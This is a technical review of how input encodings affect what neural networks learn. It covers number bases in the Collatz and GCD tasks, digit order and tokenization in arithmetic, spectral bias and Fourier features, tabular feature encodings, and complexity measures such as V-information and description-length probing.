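The odd-base networks did worse at predicting only k and k′ than at the full task, even though solving the full task is enough to work out k and k′. Charton and Narayanan suggest that training gets stuck on always answering (1, 1), because that answer gets at least one of the two numbers right 75% of the time and small changes to the weights bring little improvement. Low accuracy can therefore come from a training problem rather than a complex target.

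Each base needs more than one run. Base 7 reached 70.2% accuracy in the main results but 36.9% in a later comparison in the same work. Both values are steps on the staircase, so the two runs apparently stopped at different steps. It is better to list the runs separately, because their average of about 54% is close to a step that neither run ended on.

### Greatest common divisors

In the Collatz experiments, the base mainly changed how much the networks learned, but it can also change what they learn. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two numbers up to a million. Accuracy ranged from about 61% in large prime bases to 96.8% in base 420, and was 61.8% in base 11.

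Each network learned a list of divisors and answered with the largest one that divides both inputs. At first the list contained only products of the base's prime factors, so for two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 15, the networks answered 1 in base 2, 5 in base 10 and 15 in base 30.

In base 2, this means counting the zeros at the end. Eight is 1000 and twelve is 1100, so they share two final zeros and the network correctly outputs 4. Seven is 111 and fourteen is 1110, so they share none and the network outputs 1 instead of 7.

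This rule makes it possible to calculate the accuracy in advance. Two random numbers have greatest common divisor k with probability 6/(π²k²). Adding this up over all products of the base's prime factors p gives

accuracy = (6/π²) × the product of p²/(p² − 1) over those primes.

| Base | Prime factors | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 61.3% | 61.8% |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 71.2% | 71.7% |
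| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% |

The powers of different primes in a greatest common divisor are independent, so multiplying the factors is correct. Charton combines the primes differently and predicts 80.3% for base 15 and 88.6% for base 10, which fits the measurements less well.

A network that always answers 1 is right for 6/π², or 60.8%, of random pairs, so the base 11 network had learned almost nothing. Charton's second test makes this clear by using every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 equally often. The base 11 network got 2 of the 100 divisors right, and the base 420 network got 38.

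A random relabelling needs more care here than in the Collatz task. With hundreds of millions of training pairs, each number up to a million appears hundreds of times, so a network could memorize which codes stand for even numbers. The test set should contain numbers that never appear in training, not just new pairs of familiar numbers.

Network size hardly matters. In base 30, a transformer with about 300,000 weights got 93.3% and one with 714 million got 93.4%, while in base 31 every size got about 61%. Charton found a similar pattern in two kinds of recurrent network.

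The training data matter much more. When Charton drew the numbers evenly from 1 to a million, 90% of them were above 100,000. Drawing them log-uniformly instead, so that one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones, narrowed the range across bases to between 94% and 99%. Base 11 had been 30 points behind base 6, but it now reached 97.4%, compared with 96.9% for base 6. A ranking of encodings may therefore hold only for one way of sampling the training examples.

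The result may also depend on when training stops. In base 625, a power of 5, the network didn't learn to recognize a common factor of 2 until it had seen about 190 million examples, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that it couldn't.

### Digit order in addition

A gentler re-encoding keeps the base and reverses the digits. Addition shows why this might help:

457 + 542 = 999

457 + 543 = 1000

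Raising one final digit by one changes every digit of the answer, so someone who writes the answer from the left must look at the last digits before writing anything. Someone who works from the right can do the second sum one column at a time. 7 + 3 is 10, so they write 0 and carry 1. Then 5 + 4 + 1 is 10, so they do the same again. This happens once more before they write the final 1.

Most language models generate one token (a chunk of text) at a time, so each digit of the answer becomes part of the input for the next digit. Reversing the answer therefore changes the encoded function even though the question stays the same. If the model writes the answer from right to left, a single rule with 200 cases (ten values for each of the two digits, with or without a carry) covers every column. The model can compute the carry from the previous column, which produces one exactly when its two digits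 add up to more than the digit written below them. If the model writes from left to right, even the first digit of the answer can depend on every digit of the question.

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with 10.6 million weights on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits. It got 87.2% of test sums right when the answer's digits were in the usual order and 99.97% when they were reversed, but the reversed examples also had a dollar sign at each end. In an appendix, when they added dollar signs to the usual-order examples, accuracy rose from 88.2% to 97.8%. Padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length worked equally well. About three quarters of the original gap therefore came from marking where the sum begins and ends.

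When both formats had dollar signs, the network still needed fewer examples to learn the reversed sums. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also found faster learning with reversed answers when all numbers had a fixed length.

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when networks added four numbers instead of two, with faster learning when answers were in the usual order. They measured the error on each digit separately and found that, in both formats, the networks learned the leading digit first and the last digit last.

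Their explanation is that the networks first learn what they can predict from single digits of the input. If one of the numbers is in the 900s, the total is likely to be large, so that number's leading digit alone helps predict the total. The number's last digit alone doesn't help predict the total's last digit, because the other three numbers can shift that digit to any value. In an experiment that supports this explanation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the leading digit of every answer with a random one, and the networks failed to learn the lower digits.

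The conflict with the earlier result is unexplained. Zhao and colleagues used a million examples and drew the numbers evenly, while Lee and colleagues used far fewer and balanced them by the number of carries. Either difference, or the number of addends, could be responsible. In any case, a short rule for each step doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the steps in that order.

For multiplication, reversing the digits helps when one of the numbers has a single digit, but *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found no obvious benefit from reversal alone when both numbers are long. An experimenter can also search for a good digit order instead of assuming one. The automatic search in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) rediscovered the reversed order for short products but failed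 on longer ones, where even that order was too hard to learn.

### How language models split numbers

Large language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use a separate token for each digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

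Three-digit tokens are base 1000 digits only if the grouping starts from the right, so that 1234567 becomes 1, 234, 567. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 groups from the left, which gives 123, 456, 7. This is not a number base, because the value of a token depends on how many digits follow it. The token 123 stands for 1,230 in 1234 and for 12,300 in 12345. To add two numbers of different lengths, the model has to realign them first.

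Grouping digits from the right seems to help considerably. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which commas after every third digit from the right improved integer arithmetic by up to 20%. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave the best arithmetic performance. Single-digit tokens make sequences longer, however, as the survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

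These comparisons change the output as well as the input. A model with three-digit tokens must produce a three-digit answer in one step, whereas a model with single-digit tokens can produce it one digit at a time. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) concludes that the two kinds of model learn fundamentally different tasks.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found evidence of this inside the models by trying to read the digits of a sum from their internal activity. When Gemma and Mistral, which use single-digit tokens, were writing the hundreds digit, the units digit was barely detectable. In Llama 3, which uses three-digit tokens, all three digits were detectable. The paper proposes that the single-digit models look only one column ahead for a carry.

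When adding two numbers, looking one column ahead is usually enough to determine the carry. It fails on sums such as 457 + 345, where the tens add up to 9 and the carry into the hundreds depends on the units. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten. With four numbers, the units can carry as much as 3, so the tens column leaves the carry uncertain about three times as often.

Other designs give each number a single token. xVal puts the number's size directly into the vector that the model reads. This works well for estimating values between known ones, but *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme* notes that it discards the exact digits, so it doesn't suit exact arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) proposes an alternative, BitTokens, and lists nine requirements for a good number encoding. The paper tests BitTokens only in small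 language models, and using it in a large one would also require a reliable way to find the numbers in ordinary text.

### Separating the base from what changes with it

A difference in results between bases could come from sequence length, the number of symbols or the answer format, rather than from how well the digits suit the task.

| Possible cause | How it would show | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
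| Sequence length | Accuracy changes steadily as the base grows, and within a base longer numbers do worse | Compare neighboring bases, or pad all numbers to one length |
| Vocabulary size | Errors concentrate on digits that were rare in training | Compare neighboring bases, or train for longer in the larger base |
| Output format | The gap shrinks when every network answers in the same format | Vary the input base and the output base separately |

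Comparing neighboring bases is the easiest way to control for length and vocabulary, because both stay nearly the same. Numbers up to a trillion need at most nine digits in base 31 and eight in bases 32 and 33, but Charton and Narayanan's networks scored 71%, 99.7% and 89% in these three bases. For greatest common divisors, accuracy fell from 94.7% in base 30 to 61.3% in base 31. The differences in length and vocabulary are too small to explain these changes in accuracy.

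Switching between distant bases may well affect learning, and not always in the expected direction. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, couldn't get their network to learn decimal multiplication until they wrote each decimal digit as four bits, which made the sequences four times as long. After training on five-digit numbers, two of their five networks multiplied 50-digit numbers with less than 1% error. They also marked the first bit of each digit, so the smaller alphabet may not be the only reason for the improvement.

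A random relabelling keeps sequence length and vocabulary fixed, but it can't measure their effect if the network then scores zero in every base, as it would in the Collatz task. Copying is a better test of that effect. If a network has trouble repeating its input in base 2, sequence length is a problem even without arithmetic.

Larger bases also add weights, because each symbol needs its own vector. These extra weights are unlikely to explain Charton's results, because network size mattered little there, but size may matter more in other tasks.

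The output format affects the score even if the network is equally good at every digit. Suppose it gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently, and an answer counts only if all its digits are correct. A number near a trillion has eight digits in base 32 and forty in base 2, so the network would get 92% of such answers right in base 32 but only 67% in base 2. Yes/no answers avoid this problem. If the answer has to be a number, testing every input base with every output base separates the effect of the input encoding from that of the output format, which an experiment can't do if input and output always share a base.

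The last choice is whether to match the number of training examples or the number of digits across bases. With equal numbers of examples, a base 2 network processes about five times as many digits as a base 32 network, while with equal numbers of digits it trains on about a fifth as many examples. Neither is the only fair comparison, so it is best to plot accuracy against both and check whether the ranking of the bases changes.

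## Choosing coordinates for continuous inputs

A continuous quantity, such as a temperature or a position, can be written on many scales, just as a whole number can be written in many bases. The scale determines how rapidly a function of the quantity varies. This matters because neural networks are biased towards slowly varying functions, a tendency called spectral bias.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, 2018) trained a network with six layers of 256 ReLUs on a sum of ten sine waves. The waves had 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles between x = 0 and x = 1. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. Small random changes to the trained weights also damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones.

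### Frequency depends on the scale

The frequency of a wave is its number of cycles per unit of input. If u = ax, then

sin(2πkx) = sin(2π(k/a)u),

so multiplying the input by a divides every frequency by a. An effect that repeats every 10 °C has a frequency of 0.1 per degree Celsius, but about 0.056 per degree Fahrenheit.

Rescaling an input x to u = ax affects how a network trains. A first-layer weight w on u has the same effect as a weight aw on x, so the starting weights on x are effectively a times as large, and gradient descent changes them a² times as fast.

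However, stretching the input doesn't always make fast waves easier to learn. A first-layer ReLU with weight w and constant c bends where wu + c = 0, or at x = −c/(aw). A large a moves these bends towards x = 0 and leaves few of them elsewhere.

Rahaman and colleagues also tried a more elaborate encoding. They turned each number z between 0 and 1 into a point in the plane,

(1 + ½ sin(2πLz)) · (cos(2πz), sin(2πz)).

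These points form a circle if L = 0 and a flower with L petals otherwise. The target was always a sum of waves with 20 to 200 cycles in z. The more petals the curve had, the more easily the network learned the high-frequency waves. With many petals, a small change in z moves the point a long way, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary rapidly along the curve. Spectral bias therefore concerns frequency in the network's input coordinates, which may differ from frequency in the coordinate the researcher has in mind.

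### A sine wave with k cycles

Suppose the target is sin(2πkx) for x between 0 and 1, with k = 50. It changes sign 99 times, so by the ReLU bound a network with one hidden layer needs at least 98 hidden units to get the sign right from x alone.

If the network instead receives the pair (cos(2πkx), sin(2πkx)), the target is simply the second input. Shifting the wave sideways by any amount φ also leaves it linear in the pair:

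sin(2πkx + φ) = cos φ · sin(2πkx) + sin φ · cos(2πkx).

A network with no hidden layer can compute this, but whoever chose the encoding had to know k. If the pair has 25 cycles instead of 50, the target is twice the product of the two inputs, which is not linear.

The pair also gives x and x + 1/50 the same code, so it doesn't record which cycle x is in and is not a re-encoding. Keeping x as a third input fixes this.

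### Fourier features

If the right frequency is unknown, one can supply many. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, replace a point v with

γ(v) = [a₁cos(2πb₁·v), a₁sin(2πb₁·v), …, aₘcos(2πbₘ·v), aₘsin(2πbₘ·v)].

Each b contains one frequency for each coordinate of v, and each a is an amplitude. In the main experiments, every amplitude was 1 and the frequencies were drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

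They explain the effect with the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another:

K(x, x′) = average of ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

Here ∇f(x) lists how the output at x responds to each weight, and the average is over random starting weights. For very wide networks and very small learning rates, K stays fixed during training and determines what the network learns. The training error then splits into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of the table of K values for all pairs of training inputs. After t steps at learning rate η, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ has shrunk by a factor of about

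e^(−ηλt).

A pattern whose eigenvalue is a thousandth as large takes a thousand times as many steps to learn. When a network takes raw coordinates as input, the eigenvalues fall rapidly with frequency, which explains spectral bias in this limit.

Fourier features change K. All the codes γ(v) have the same length, because cos² + sin² = 1, and for inputs of equal length K depends only on their inner product. That inner product is

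γ(v)·γ(v′) = Σ aⱼ² cos(2πbⱼ·(v − v′)),

so K now depends only on the difference between the two points. A pattern is then equally easy to learn wherever it lies. The earlier result on rotation invariance leads to the same conclusion without the assumption of very wide layers, because shifting every v by the same amount turns each cosine–sine pair through a fixed angle, which is a rotation.

Higher frequencies also make K fall faster with distance, so nearby points affect each other less. This makes the eigenvalues for fine detail larger relative to the rest, so the network learns the detail sooner.

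Lazzari and Liu (2023), in *Understanding the Spectral Bias of Coordinate Based MLPs Via Training Dynamics*, object that the kernel theory doesn't capture the dynamics of real networks. They found that with raw pixel coordinates, many neighboring pixels share one linear piece of the network's function. If the neighbors' colors differ sharply, their errors push the same weights in opposite directions. Fourier features spread the pixels over many more pieces. This explanation is compatible with the kernel theory and applies to networks of ordinary width.

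### Blur and noise

Tancik and colleagues tested the mapping by training a separate network on each image to predict a pixel's color from its position. Each network was trained on a quarter of the pixels in a 512 × 512 image and scored on other pixels. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios, where a score 10 points higher means one tenth of the squared error.

| Input | Photographs | Images of text |
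|---|---|---|
| Raw position | 19.32 | 18.40 |
| One cosine–sine pair per coordinate | 21.71 | 20.48 |
| Many frequencies, along the two axes only | 24.95 | 27.57 |
| Many random frequencies, in all directions | 25.57 | 30.47 |

Random frequencies reduced the typical squared error about fourfold on photographs and sixteenfold on images of text, which have sharper edges. The mapping also enlarged the network, since 256 frequencies give 512 inputs instead of two. But the extra weights can't fully explain the improvement, because the error depends strongly on σ even when the number of frequencies stays the same.

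If σ is too low, the network produces a blurred image. If σ is too high, it fits the training pixels almost perfectly but fills the gaps between them with noise, because the training pixels don't determine the fast waves. If the training pixels are 1/256 of the image's width apart, a wave with 10 cycles across the image and one with 266 can have the same values at all of those pixels and differ only between them.

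The best standard deviation σ for the frequencies was 10 for photographs and 14 for text, with positions running from 0 to 1. If positions ran from 0 to 512, the equivalent of 10 would be about 0.02. The shape of the frequency distribution mattered much less than σ. Training the frequencies along with the weights didn't help, because the frequencies stayed close to their starting values, so σ still had to be tuned.

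### Tables of numbers

Mixing the two coordinates of an image makes sense because both are positions, but mixing table columns such as age and income can do harm. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) showed this in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* by applying random rotations to the numerical columns of their classification datasets.

Methods based on decision trees did better than neural networks on the original columns, but worse after the rotation. The rotation hardly changed the accuracy of a ResNet (here a fully connected network with shortcuts between layers), while the trees lost a lot of accuracy. A tree splits the data on one column at a time, for instance at age 40. Rotation turns this split into a slanted boundary, which the tree has to approximate with a staircase of smaller splits.

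The networks didn't improve in this experiment. They had never used the original columns, which are informative because people usually record quantities that are meaningful on their own.

Grinsztajn and colleagues also smoothed the training labels, so that similar rows got similar labels. Even light smoothing markedly reduced the trees' accuracy but barely affected the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the networks had failed to learn the irregular parts of the target. However, how irregular the target is depends on the inputs' scale here too. The researchers had first transformed each column to follow a bell curve, which stretches some ranges and compresses others, so a target could be smoother or rougher in the original units.

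Encoding each column separately can help networks with both problems. Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022), in *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, tested two such encodings. The *periodic* encoding is a set of Fourier features for a single column, with trainable frequencies. The *piecewise linear* encoding divides the column's range into bins with edges b₀, b₁, …, b_T and gives each bin one number. For x within the range, this number is

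- 0 if x lies below the bin,
- 1 if x lies above it, and
- (x − bₜ₋₁)/(bₜ − bₜ₋₁) if x lies in bin t.

With bin edges at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the value 25 becomes (1, 1, 0.5, 0). This is a thermometer code with a fraction for the bin that contains the value, so it loses no information. A linear function of the code can change slope at every bin edge. Converting the column from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the code if the edges are converted too.

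Gorishniy and colleagues compared ensembles of models on eleven datasets, most of which favored tree-based models. A plain fully connected network had an average rank of 8.5, where lower is better. With periodic encoding followed by a small layer for each column, its average rank was 3.0, ahead of the tree-based models CatBoost at 3.6 and XGBoost at 4.6. As with images, the starting scale of the frequencies needed tuning.

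Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest that such encodings help largely because they break rotation invariance. Results on California Housing, a dataset of house prices, provide some support for this. Giving each column its own linear layer lowered a single network's error from 0.495 to 0.475, although this doesn't let the network compute any new functions. But piecewise linear encoding lowered the error to 0.447, so the shape of the encoding probably matters as well.

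Gorishniy and colleagues obtained that last result with bins chosen by a decision tree fitted to the training labels. Such an encoding already contains information about the task, so a low complexity score for the function that takes it as input is partly due to the tree.

### Where these encodings stand in 2026

Trees no longer have a clear lead. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark, found that neural networks caught up when given more computing time and combined into ensembles. On smaller datasets, the best results came from *foundation models*, which are pretrained on many tables and need no further training for a new one.

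Encodings for numerical columns are now standard in neural networks for tabular data, though *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the reasons for their success are still not entirely clear. The most controlled comparison, *From Uniform to Learned Knots* (Kumar, Thielmann and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 encodings with three kinds of network on 25 datasets. Piecewise linear encoding was the best overall for classification, but no encoding was consistently best for predicting quantities. Plain rescaling ranked near the bottom overall, but it was competitive in a transformer that already gives each column its own vector, where it beat piecewise linear encoding at predicting quantities. Longer encodings sometimes increased that transformer's error, which rose from 0.245 to 0.303 when one encoding based on smooth curves grew from 7 to 30 numbers per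 column.

*TabPack* (2026) introduces a periodic encoding that keeps the raw value beside the cosines, which avoids the loss of information in the sine wave example. In *Closing the gap on tabular data with Fourier and Implicit Categorical Features* (2026), Dragoi, Gogianu and Burceanu let each network use either Fourier features or a one-hot code for numerical columns that behave like categories. For example, one column in a dataset on eye movements gives the number of the assignment a person was reading, and assignment 6 need not resemble assignment 7. With these options, their convolutional network beat XGBoost on classification, but not on predicting quantities from tables that also had categorical columns.

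In foundation models for tables, the encoding is part of the model. *LimiX-2M* (2026) compares periodic, piecewise linear and other encodings for this use. It applies the same trainable layer to every encoded column, because a foundation model has to accept tables with any number of columns.

### Reporting a frequency

"This network learned a low-frequency function" is incomplete in the same way as "evenness is a simple function". A report of a frequency-based score should include the following:

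| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Units and range of each input | Switching one column from meters to centimeters divides its frequencies by 100 and leaves the other columns' frequencies alone |
| Normalization, and the data used for it | An effect that repeats every 10 °C has 0.5 cycles per standard deviation in a city where that is 5 °C, and 0.8 where it is 8 °C |
| Any nonlinear scale, such as logarithms or quantiles | A regular wave in x has no single frequency in log x |
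| Any feature map, with its frequencies or bin edges | The 50-cycle wave is linear after the right map |
| Where the score comes from: before or after the map, and at which points | 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 can't distinguish waves above 100 cycles from slower ones |

For images, "frequency" can mean how rapidly brightness varies across a picture or how rapidly the network's output varies as the picture changes. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* combines the two. It measures the change in output relative to the size of the change in the picture, once when only coarse detail is changed and once when only fine detail is changed, then divides the coarse result by the fine one. Dividing all pixel values by 255 would multiply both results by 255, so the ratio doesn't depend on the units of brightness. It does depend on the cutoffs for coarse and fine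 detail, which the paper sets at 25% and 80% of the maximum frequency.

Whether one network looks more complex than another can also depend on which images the researcher uses to measure them. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found that training changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR10 tended to raise the learned function's frequency overall but lower it near examples of each class.

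## Measuring complexity in terms of learned features

People choose a network's input encoding before training, but training produces further encodings inside the network. Each layer turns its input into a new vector, which is the only input to the next layer. A function can therefore be complex when written in terms of the raw inputs but simple in terms of the features the network has learned.

### Modular addition

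Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With modulus 113, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network soon memorized the training pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

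The numbers were one-hot vectors, so the raw function is a table with 12,769 entries. The trained network first replaces each number a with the pair

cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113,

for a few whole-number frequencies k. These are like hand-made Fourier features, except that the network learned which frequencies to use. The later layers then combine the pairs for a and b:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb),

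and similarly for the sine. Finally, each possible answer c gets the score

score(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)),

where the αₖ are weights, and the network picks the answer with the highest score. Wrapping around needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a + b moves every wave through a whole number of cycles.

In the main network, five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) explained 95% of the variance in the scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. This is good evidence that the network uses the formula.

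Every cosine is 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With the five frequencies above and equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.6, because a number that is close to the answer on one circle is usually far from it on another.

The number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks with one hidden layer that read one-hot vectors directly learn every available frequency, which is 56 for modulus 113. With a trainable embedding (a learned vector for each number) or a second hidden layer, the count grows only as the logarithm of the modulus. The number of learned features therefore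 depends on the network as well as the task.

The input encoding may matter less here than expected. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network that received the numbers as pictures also learned periodic features and combined them by the same trigonometric rule.

### Multiplication in the wrong order

Finding a frequency inside a network requires listing the inputs in some order, and the order chosen can make the results misleading. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found that networks used all frequencies, which made the learned algorithm look quite different from the one for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that this finding came from listing the numbers in their usual order.

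Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3 after division by 113. Nguyen listed the numbers by that exponent, called the *discrete logarithm*. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product, 243, is 3⁵. Dividing 243 by 113 leaves remainder 17, so 17 has exponent 5.

| Measurement on the same trained network | Usual order | Order of exponents |
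|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding on few frequencies (Gini coefficient, from 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Hidden units tuned to a single frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The mechanism appeared with about 80% of random seeds, so it isn't the only solution that training can reach.

The earlier result on one-hot codes shows why multiplication could not have been inherently harder for this network. Renaming each number by its exponent turns multiplication modulo 113, without zero, into addition modulo 112. Because the two tasks differ only in how the numbers are named, a network with one-hot inputs and one output per answer must, on average, learn them equally well from equivalent training sets, as long as its training method treats all positions alike.

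### Why everything is simple in the last layer

If h is the vector of features in the last hidden layer, an ordinary network's output is

Wh + c,

where W is a table of weights and c a list of constants. Every function the network computes is therefore linear in those features. This holds for modular addition, but it also holds for a network that has memorized random labels. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues was already linear in its last-layer features when it had memorized the training pairs and was still failing on the rest.

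Calling a function simple in terms of learned features is uninformative if the features come from the last layer of a network trained on that function. Using those features is like adding the correct answer to the front of every input's code. The statement is informative if the features come from a network trained before anyone chose the task, or if the measure of the function's complexity includes the complexity of the features.

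Charging gives a two-part count:

total cost = cost of the features + cost of the function given the features.

For modular addition, writing out the table takes 12,769 × log₂113, or about 87,000 bits. Specifying five of the 56 frequencies takes about 22 bits. If the frequencies have equal weights, the only other thing to describe is the formula, which takes a short program whose length depends on the programming language, as Kolmogorov complexity does. A random table of the same size is also linear in suitable features, but those features have to contain the table, so for nearly all such tables, describing the features and the function together still takes close to 87,000 bits.

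### Which feature a network adopts as data grows

Nobody can write down the features of most networks by hand, so Marty and colleagues estimate their cost from how fast a network learns. If a predictor p has description length L(p), its total cost on N examples is

L(p) + N × (average of −log₂ p(y|x)),

where p(y|x) is the probability it gives to the correct label. To estimate L(p), they train networks on more and more examples, measure the loss on the examples that come next, and add up the excess over the final loss. This is the area between the learning curve and its final level. It gives a single charge for the features and the function that uses them.

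The first part is paid once, while the second grows with N. A cheap, inaccurate feature should therefore win on small datasets and an expensive, accurate one on large datasets. They cost the same when

N = (L₂ − L₁)/(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂),

where ℓ is the average number of bits per label. Suppose color gives the right label 75% of the time and the shape of a digit always does. Color leaves 0.81 bits per label to pay, and shape leaves none. If shape costs 8,000 bits more to learn, the switch should come at about 9,900 examples.

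Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, training networks to tell whether each digit was at least 5. To measure the complexity of one feature, they shuffled the others so that only that feature could help predict the label. In the first experiment, color was the simple but unreliable feature, and the networks switched from relying on color to relying on shape as the dataset grew.

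The second experiment shows that more data can make a network less reliable in new conditions. Shape now predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Color indicated opposite labels in two equally common groups of images, so it was useless alone, but a watermark in the last column of pixels identified the group. To use the watermark, the network had to memorize 100 patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones, which would fail on images from a new group.

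Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory, though only in small, fully connected networks on simple images. The real networks also switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch because each candidate predictor uses separate features.

L(p) still depends on the encoding. If the codes represented each watermark's group as a single bit, with the rest of the pattern stored elsewhere, the network would have much less to memorize and should switch sooner.

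### Information that a learner can use

*Mutual information* may seem a natural way to measure how good an encoding X is for predicting an answer Y. It is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. But a one-to-one re-encoding only renames the values of X, so it leaves I(X;Y) unchanged. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, even if nobody without the key can read it.

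Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with *V-information*, which counts only what a chosen family V of predictors can use. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average of −log₂ p(y|x) that any predictor in V can approach, and H_V(Y) the lowest for predictors that ignore x. Then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, processing the input can increase V-information, as decrypting a message does. A network layer can likewise make information usable without adding any.

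A small example uses the numbers 0 to 15. Let V be logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a smooth function to get a probability. Each task below has as many yes answers as no answers.

| Encoding | Task | Mutual information | V-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Odd | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Binary | Odd number of ones | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Gray | Odd | 1 bit | 0 bits |
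| One-hot | Odd | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One-hot | Any other balanced labeling | 1 bit | 1 bit |

For "odd" in binary, increasing the weight on the last bit brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. In Gray code, each bit is equally common among the odd and the even numbers, so no small change from zero weights reduces the loss. Because the loss of logistic regression is convex, no large change does either. The best the model can do is predict ½ for every number, which gives a loss of one bit per number.

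The one-hot rows show that V-information also has the last-layer problem. It uses the best predictor in V without accounting for how hard that predictor is to find, so any features that make every labeling linear get the maximum score. It can still detect some re-encodings that mutual information can't, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare the internal features of networks.

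In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add a time limit to the two-part count. Among the models that run within the limit, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. The length of that model is the data's *epiplexity*, which is meant to capture the structure a limited learner can extract, and the remaining bits count as randomness. Like Marty and colleagues, they can estimate the model's length from the area under a loss curve. A deterministic transformation can change both parts. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator comes from a short program but looks random to any learner without enough time to break the generator.

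### Probing with description length

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the frozen features of a larger network. High accuracy can mean that the features make the property easy to read, or that the probe has memorized the answers.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort as well. Imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who knows only the features. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a model. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next, and they repeat this with a growing training set. The total number of bits is the *online code* length:

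t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | probe trained on all earlier blocks),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and K the number of possible labels. A probe that needs many examples pays for them in the early blocks.

This separates the cases that V-information could not. Suppose the sender transmits the 16 labels for "odd" one at a time, in random order. With binary codes, a learner that considers only eight rules (the four bits and their opposites) and gives them equal initial weight needs log₂8 = 3 bits in total. With one-hot codes, a permutation-invariant learner can base its prediction for a new number only on the labels so far. There are 12,870 ways to arrange eight yeses and eight noes, so it needs at least log₂12,870, or about 13.7 bits, on average. The average is the same for every other balanced labeling.

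Voita and Titov tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also gave each word a random part of speech, which a probe can only memorize. On the lowest layer, which doesn't use context, the probe did better on the random labels:

| Layer | Labels | Accuracy | Online code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Real | 93.7% | 173 kilobits |
| Lowest | Random | 96.3% | 302 kilobits |
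| Next | Real | 97.5% | 96 kilobits |
| Next | Random | 91.9% | 515 kilobits |

Accuracy on the lowest layer was higher for the random labels in eight of the ten probe designs tested, while a second way of calculating description length gave shorter lengths for the real labels in all ten.

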